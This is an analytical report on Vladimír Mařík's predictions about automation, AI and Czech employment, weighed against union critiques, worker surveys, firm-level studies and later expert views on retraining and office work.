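Mařík's answer on jobs had shifted by March 2024, when chatbots had made office workers worry about AI. He told Hospodářské noviny that every big change brings fear of unemployment, and that every technological revolution had eventually created more jobs than it destroyed. He acknowledged that some white-collar workers felt threatened for the first time in history, but he saw no need for fear because people would "simply retrain", learn to work with AI systems and get the most out of them.

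In 2018 Mařík expected retraining to move people into jobs in hospitals and schools, while in 2024 he expected it to teach them to use AI, presumably often in the jobs they already had. That is more realistic for a 50-year-old accountant. But if one accountant with AI can do the work of three, training all three won't keep them all employed unless customers want much more accounting. In 2024 he did not repeat the idea of sharing the remaining work.

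The argument from history was also new, and it is better than a question about queues. But "in the end" can be a long time for people who lose their jobs, and the new jobs often go to other people. The 2016 report had also presented a repeat of history as less certain. The danger to white-collar work was not new to Czech forecasters, who had been worried about office clerks since 2015.

Elsewhere in the interview, Mařík said that Czech companies were losing competitiveness and some were going bankrupt, and he thought they could not become competitive again without using AI on a massive scale. This is a stronger argument, although he did not present it as one about jobs. Workers lose their jobs when a company goes bankrupt, so too little automation could eliminate more jobs than too much. He added that Czech companies kept making screws for cars and components for computers because the country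 had no complex product of its own. His team had recommended drones as such a product five years earlier.

This is plausible for companies that compete with foreign ones, but it leaves open how many people a successful automated company would employ. In the same supplement Pavel Diviš, the founder of the engineering supplier TGS, said that companies that were still digitising were looking for ways to replace people. Mařík was not neutral about the policy either. He was then chairman of CertiCon and vice-chairman of the government's research council, and he wanted the state to spend much more on AI research.

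He also spoke about a book he had just finished with colleagues. It came out that November as *Why Not to Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, by Mařík, Michal Trčka, David Černý and others, and CIIRC CTU's *Why not to worry about artificial intelligence?* described it as a sober and expertly informed view. Vojtěch Petráček, the rector who had dismissed Mařík in 2018, was the guest of honour at the launch. Jitka Špeciánová and Petr Špecián wrote the chapter on labour markets, so it can't stand in for Mařík's own opinion. Later that month Mařík opened a conference with the same title, according to CIIRC CTU's *Why not be afraid of artificial intelligence?*

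Since then he has emphasised research and industry. Trčka interviewed Mařík for the magazine Academix revue in December 2024, and CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in Academix revue* summarises his case for investing much more in AI and robotics and making better use of Czech know-how. In 2025 he told Čabáková that researchers at his university had all expected the era of AI and knew that the country had to be ready for it. That September he spoke to a trade magazine about the economy and how society can adapt to AI, and CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík in MM Průmyslové spektrum* presents sharing knowledge as his key to success. He does not return to the forecast about jobs in any known interview from 2026.

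### Schools and universities

In 2018 Mařík complained that the Czech education system rewards greyness. He told Bendová that universities receive money per head, not for excellence, so talented young people leave because they can't get past a mass of narrow-minded colleagues. Czech schools, he said, turn out large numbers of identical graduates, "an army of soldiers without a commanding elite". He believed that the top few per cent decide how well a nation does, and that without them Czechia would increasingly become an assembly plant for countries with visionaries.

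The point about incentives makes sense, because a university paid per student gains by admitting more students and gains little by spending extra on the best. But Mařík gave no figures on how many talented people leave or why, and higher pay abroad could draw them away however universities are funded. The institute he founded would also benefit if the state paid for excellence.

His criticism of how universities are run goes back even further. In late 2017 he said in Czech Leaders' *Vladimír Mařík* that academic senates "with great powers but no responsibilities" govern them and value publications and lessons above putting research to use. He said this before his dismissal, so that quarrel cannot be the only reason for the complaint. In 2024 he objected that an undergraduate had become chair of his university's senate, and said that the state should not let students decide the direction of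 institutions with budgets in the billions. He wanted a new law on universities, which people had been demanding without success for 25 years.

In the 2017 interview Mařík also said that his institute was "supporting Industry 4.0 and Society 4.0". The plans he then described were for research on factories, cities, regions and energy, not employment. But he wanted students to try the complex software that large companies use, so that they could later help smaller companies adopt it.

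He has said less about schools. Around 2020 he gave an interview to the magazine Logistics News, whose headline CIIRC CTU gives as *Much is going to change, and school system should be the first*. In 2024 he told Hospodářské noviny that AI should be part of the curriculum from basic school, which Czech children start at about six. He compared AI to "a better screwdriver", which can put your eye out if you use it badly. He also wanted schools and public campaigns to teach critical thinking, because many people are too overwhelmed by the internet to check what they read.

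These proposals might prepare today's children quite well. They do much less for adults who have to change occupation soon, even though his forecast depends on those adults. An assembly worker who loses their job and wants to become a nurse needs a place on a course, an income while studying and a teacher with time for beginners. Mařík did not say who would provide or pay for any of this. If the state based more university funding on excellence and less on student numbers, without increasing the total, universities would have less reason to admit such people, although the 2016 report recommended that they offer more adult education.

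The two aims are compatible if there is enough money for both. Outstanding engineers could found companies that employ many ordinary workers, and Mařík seems to have had something like this in mind when he warned about the assembly plant. But this would take years, and most people who lost their jobs in the meantime would still need a course.

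## How were these views received, and what has happened to Czech jobs since?

Sociologists and trade unions accepted that machines would change Czech work but objected that industry had too much say in how this happened. Many factory employees feared for their jobs. Up to 2018, however, economists detected no fall in employment at the firms that automated. This evidence comes from a time when few Czech firms had robots, and it is a poor guide to the effects of the AI now reaching office work.

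### Who gains from calling it a revolution?

In *Demokratizace společnosti 4.0*, an essay published in the daily Lidové noviny on 5 August 2017, Vostal and Paleček (2017) asked who benefits from describing the current wave of automation as a radical industrial revolution. Filip Vostal is a sociologist at the Czech Academy of Sciences and Lukáš Paleček works in digital education. They argued that industry and finance were trying to turn ideas about the future to their own advantage by defining what was "inevitable" or "disruptive". They also feared that no idea of the public interest could stand up to the well-prepared agendas of industrialists and global capital.

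Vostal and Paleček wanted citizens to "hack" the term Industry 4.0 and use it to work out legal, social, ethical and economic rules for new technology, rather than try to stop automation. They pointed out that people who lived through earlier industrial revolutions had no vote and no guaranteed rights, whereas Czechs today can press their representatives for a strategy instead of adapting to whatever industry demands. They saw retraining as only one part of this and were just as concerned about who owns the technology and who gets to use it. They also suggested that it might be time to take universal basic income seriously.

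They do not name Mařík, but they praise the government's version of the 2016 report for tackling sensitive subjects and outlining measures that might look radical. They had also written a foreword to it, which they described as much less polemical than the essay. The foreword is presumably the opening text about *R.U.R.* in the later version. They were therefore criticising the triumphant tone of the public debate more than the report itself.

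Mařík's team could answer part of the criticism. The labour chapter did discuss income and social rights, and the draft went to a joint council of government, employers and unions before the cabinet approved it. But the team had already written the text by then, with a great deal of help from the Confederation of Industry, so it was fair to ask who benefits.

The essay is weaker on evidence and remedies. Its examples of harmful technology are Airbnb and Google, and it includes no case of a Czech company using talk of a revolution to get a policy it wanted. Vostal and Paleček proposed forums where regulators, businesspeople, engineers, sociologists and ordinary users would discuss the technology, but they did not explain what would happen if such a forum disagreed with the foreign owner of a car plant.

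### The unions' objections

The unions had a longer list of complaints, mostly about the report itself. *Současný stav realizace sociálního dialogu ve Společnosti 4.0 v České republice* (Šulc, Fassmann and colleagues, 2019) sets them out for ČMKOS. Mařík's team finished a working version of the government text at the end of March 2016, and ČMKOS discussed it on 20 April and sent comments. It supported the basic idea but complained that it had not taken part from the beginning and so could not give the chapter teams its suggestions in time.

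ČMKOS's main objection was that the report was too technical. It thought the change would affect the whole of society and wanted a broader title. It was already using "Society 4.0" as a working term, according to Šulc and colleagues.

The unions also complained that the report paid almost no attention to the wider economy. They saw Industry 4.0 only as a means of freeing Czech firms from their role as appendages of multinational corporations. They estimated that about 300 billion crowns a year, or 6–7% of GDP, flowed out of the country, although companies reinvested some of it. A factory can become far more productive without its workers gaining much if the owners take the profit abroad. By 2024, Mařík's criticism of subcontracting had come close to the unions' view.

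On jobs, ČMKOS objected to several specific proposals:

- **Flexible work.** The unions said that "flexibility" usually meant weaker legal protection and lower pay. They wanted the text to stress "flexicurity" instead. The February version had already used the word, so the dispute was really about how much security workers would get.
- **Lower taxes on labour.** Czech labour costs were only about a third of those in more advanced EU countries, the unions argued, so they were not what was holding back employment. Lower contributions could also leave the pension system short of money, as had happened before.
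- **Self-employment.** ČMKOS feared that firms would use it to hire people as nominal contractors who in practice worked like employees.

The unions also wanted a fuller account of how many people might become unemployed and what the state would do for them. They believed digitisation should allow shorter working hours without lower pay. Mařík left the question of pay open when he talked about sharing out the remaining work.

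The government kept the title but changed some of the text. Later that year it decided to set up the Alliance Society 4.0, which Šulc and colleagues regarded as significant progress. But the alliance gave the unions no guarantee about hours or pay. In 2019 they still thought the safety net for people who lose their jobs was underfunded.

### What factory employees thought

Soukupová, Adamová and Krninská (2020), in *Industry 4.0*, anonymously surveyed 435 employees of large Czech manufacturers in 2017 and 2018. They chose firms with more than 250 staff because they expected these to automate first. Of the employees surveyed, 64% said they saw Industry 4.0 as a potential threat to their job. By contrast, a 2017 survey by the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, which they cite, found that only 12% of employers worldwide expected digitisation to lead to job losses.

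About 40% of the employees could not explain what Industry 4.0 was. Soukupová and colleagues blame negative news coverage for much of the fear and want employers to inform staff better. That might help, but employees who don't know the term can still see robots being installed near them. An employer's expectation that total staff numbers will hold up also doesn't reassure someone who might lose their own job.

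The researchers describe the typical worried employee as a woman aged 30 to 45 who works as a production operator and has an apprenticeship certificate. This profile is less reliable than the 64% figure because it includes job position and education, which did not help to predict who felt threatened. Only age and sex did in the researchers' discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for traits that separate two groups.

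The published formulas also give an odd result. Each employee gets two scores, one for feeling threatened and one for not, and the higher score decides the group. If *a* is age in years and *s* is the code for sex, the first score minus the second is:

0.479*a* + 0.120*s* − 13.139

The result is positive for anyone older than about 27, and a person's sex shifts that boundary by only about three months. The formula therefore places a 60-year-old man further into the threatened group than a 35-year-old woman, so it doesn't support the claim that middle-aged women are the most worried.

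### Ten years without job losses?

CzechTrade's *Industry 4.0 in the Czech Republic* (2025) makes the most confident claim about what happened next, describing "ten years of automation with no job losses". The Morocco team of CzechTrade, the state agency that promotes Czech exports, wrote the article in March 2025. It contains no figures and credits only the website of the Czech daily Deník N, without an author, headline or date, so readers can't check how anyone counted the jobs. It also acknowledges that some traditional occupations are gradually disappearing, so the claim can mean at most that new jobs have made up for the old ones.

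*Polarizace českých podniků v důsledku Průmyslu 4.0* (Jurajda, 2020), a study for the Confederation of Industry, provides better evidence. Jurajda carried it out with a team at CERGE-EI, an economics institute in Prague. A survey company contacted 4,084 firms with at least ten employees in spring 2020, and 1,094 replied. The team counted a firm as an adopter if it had invested in robots, other automation or AI in the previous ten years, and linked the answers to records of staff, wages and company accounts.

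Adopters tend to be larger and more productive to begin with, so comparing them directly with other firms would be misleading. The team instead compared how the two groups changed between 2011 and 2018. If an adopter grew from 400 to 450 workers while a similar firm without the technology grew from 400 to 430, the team would attribute only the extra 20 jobs to the technology, because both firms may have benefited from the same economic boom.

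| Outcome in 2018 | Adopters compared with other firms |
|---|---|
| Employees per firm | about 137 more, but not statistically significant |
| Value produced per hour worked | about 142 crowns more |
| Gross monthly pay | about 3,300 to 3,800 crowns more |

The employment estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from a loss of about 20 jobs per firm to a gain of about 300, so Jurajda concluded that the technology had not yet significantly changed employment. Adopters also did not employ significantly fewer unskilled workers or people with only a basic education. This does not support the 2016 report's firm prediction that low-skilled industrial jobs would decline. The pay result is more reliable because the team followed individual employees and so accounted for lasting differences in their education and talent.

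Employers also reported few dismissals. Among firms with robots, 94% said they had dismissed between 0% and 10% of their staff because of the robots. That range is wide enough to include a plant that dismissed 45 of its 500 workers.

The comparison also can't show what happened to jobs across the country. If an automated firm takes orders from a competitor and hires 50 people while the competitor lets 60 go, the country loses ten jobs, but the method would show the automated firm doing better by 110 jobs. A firm that went bankrupt before 2020 could not answer the survey.

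Another problem is that the employment data end in 2018. Manufacturers most often named 2018 and 2019 when the team asked which years they had made larger purchases of robots, so the data capture little of those robots' effect on jobs.

### Why low unemployment proves little

Czech unemployment stayed low for most of the decade after 2016, which fits Mařík's prediction that people would find other work. But it would probably have stayed low even if he had been wrong about retraining, because employers were short of staff and the population was ageing. For example, a plant that replaces ten retiring welders with robots cuts ten jobs without making anyone unemployed.

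The study of firms that adopted robots offers a hint that labour shortages mattered. The regions with the most industrial workers had some of the lowest shares of firms with robots. Jurajda hypothesizes that firms may automate more where they struggle to find qualified people. If he is right, many Czech robots did work that firms could not find people to do, and robots could have a different effect in a recession.

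Jobs can disappear without unemployment rising, as happened in Germany. Soukupová and colleagues cite an estimate that each robot there removed two jobs on average, while workers shifted into services. A national unemployment rate doesn't measure that shift, or whether the new jobs paid as well as the old ones.

Manufacturing's share of Czech value added rose from 21% in 2010 to 23% in 2022, according to Czech Statistical Office data in Národní vzdělávací fond's *Vliv změn na trhu práce v souvislosti s rostoucím využíváním nových technologií* (2025). Output figures like these have a similar weakness, because industry could produce a larger share of the country's income with fewer workers if each of them produced more.

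Czech firms have also been slow to adopt the technology. After adjusting the survey to match Czech firms as a whole, Jurajda estimated that only 8% had introduced robots and 4% AI. Robots were far more common in large firms, so the firms with robots employed 22% of the workers covered. Labour's share of Czech GDP had fluctuated around 51%, while in the United States and the EU it had slowly declined.

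More recent figures suggest this has changed only gradually. In 2024 about 7% of Czech firms with ten or more employees reached the highest level of an EU index of digital technology. That matches the EU average but is about half the share in Finland, Denmark and Belgium, according to Národní vzdělávací fond. Between 2022 and 2024 the Czech share rose by three percentage points and the Finnish share by ten. The index is only a rough guide to automation, because firms also score points for fast internet, online meetings and cybersecurity training.

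In CIIRC's *The only workable vision for economic transformation is Industry 4.0*, Mařík dismisses "Industry 5.0" as a buzzword because "we have not currently completed" the fourth industrial revolution. If he is right, it is too early to treat the lack of mass unemployment as evidence that his optimism was justified or that others' fears were wrong.

### Did displaced workers retrain?

Mařík's forecast depended on people moving to new occupations, but the employers' survey found little retraining. In 63% of the firms with robots, no more than a tenth of employees had moved to another workplace because of the robots. In almost three quarters of the firms that answered a further question about qualifications, no more than a fifth of the employees who moved had needed new or higher ones.

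This is good for those workers, because moving to a new position they can fill straight away is easier than taking a course. But it is weak evidence that large numbers of people can retrain, since few of them had to try. The survey also covered people who stayed with the same employer, so it can't show whether a dismissed assembly worker became a nurse, took a worse-paid job or stopped looking for work.

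The people who moved needed new qualifications more often when firms introduced AI than when they introduced robots. No more than a tenth of them did in 28% of the firms that introduced AI, compared with half of the firms that introduced robots. The percentages imply that only 32 firms answered this question about AI, so the difference may be partly chance. AI also changed the work of people who stayed in their jobs. About 16% of the firms that had introduced it said that it had considerably altered the jobs of at least nine in ten employees. These figures are from 2020, before chatbots had reached most offices.

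### Office work and newer AI

The Czech Fiscal Council (Národní rozpočtová rada), an independent body that monitors public finances, takes a view close to Mařík's. It argues mainly from history in *Umělá inteligence nám práci nevezme. Změní ji* ("AI won't take our work. It will change it"). Much of the population once worked on the land. Machines and fertiliser then allowed far fewer people to grow far more food, and the rest moved into industry, health care, education, finance and occupations that earlier generations could not have imagined.

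The council concedes that AI will be harder to cope with than earlier technology because it also affects administrative, analytical and creative work. This weakens the comparison with farming more than the council acknowledges. Farm workers' children could move into offices because machines could not yet do office work. If AI takes over much of that work, people will need other kinds of jobs. The council doesn't say what those would be, though nobody in 1900 could have listed today's occupations either.

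It also acknowledges that history is no comfort to people whose qualifications lose their value. It proposes helping people learn, change occupations and start companies rather than protecting every existing job. The success of AI is particularly important because an ageing population will need more money for pensions and health care, and faster productivity growth would help pay for them. But much of that money comes from contributions on wages, so if AI raises profits while employers pay less in wages, the state will have to find another way to collect it.

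Michal Pěchouček, who defended the Czech Technical University during the dispute over Mařík's dismissal and is now its rector, expects a rougher change. In a July interview with E15 (2026), he predicted big changes within five years and said this was more likely an understatement than an exaggeration, though he called it a personal feeling. The phrase "brutal transformation of the labor market" is the reporter's summary of his warning, not a direct quotation.

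Pěchouček's disagreement with the council is narrower than that phrase suggests. He does not think technology will push people out of work completely, even in offices. He argues that the last stage of automation, which would remove human supervision altogether, is extremely expensive in both car production and software. This protects some jobs while the cost stays high, but a firm can still employ far fewer people while keeping some human supervisors.

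He also said that people will lose their jobs to someone who can work with AI, rather than to AI itself. This makes little difference to whoever loses the job, but it does make training more urgent. On training, Pěchouček is more specific than Mařík. He expects demand for psychologists to grow well beyond demand for software engineers, and fewer students to choose computer science, as is already happening in the United States, where graduates find it harder to get jobs.

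He thinks that people with a good grounding in mathematics and physics have little to fear, and he wants to combine software engineering with fields such as biomedicine and architecture. But new degree programmes need accreditation, which he says takes a very long time. He hopes to complete this during his four-year term as rector, and he expects the big changes in work within five years.
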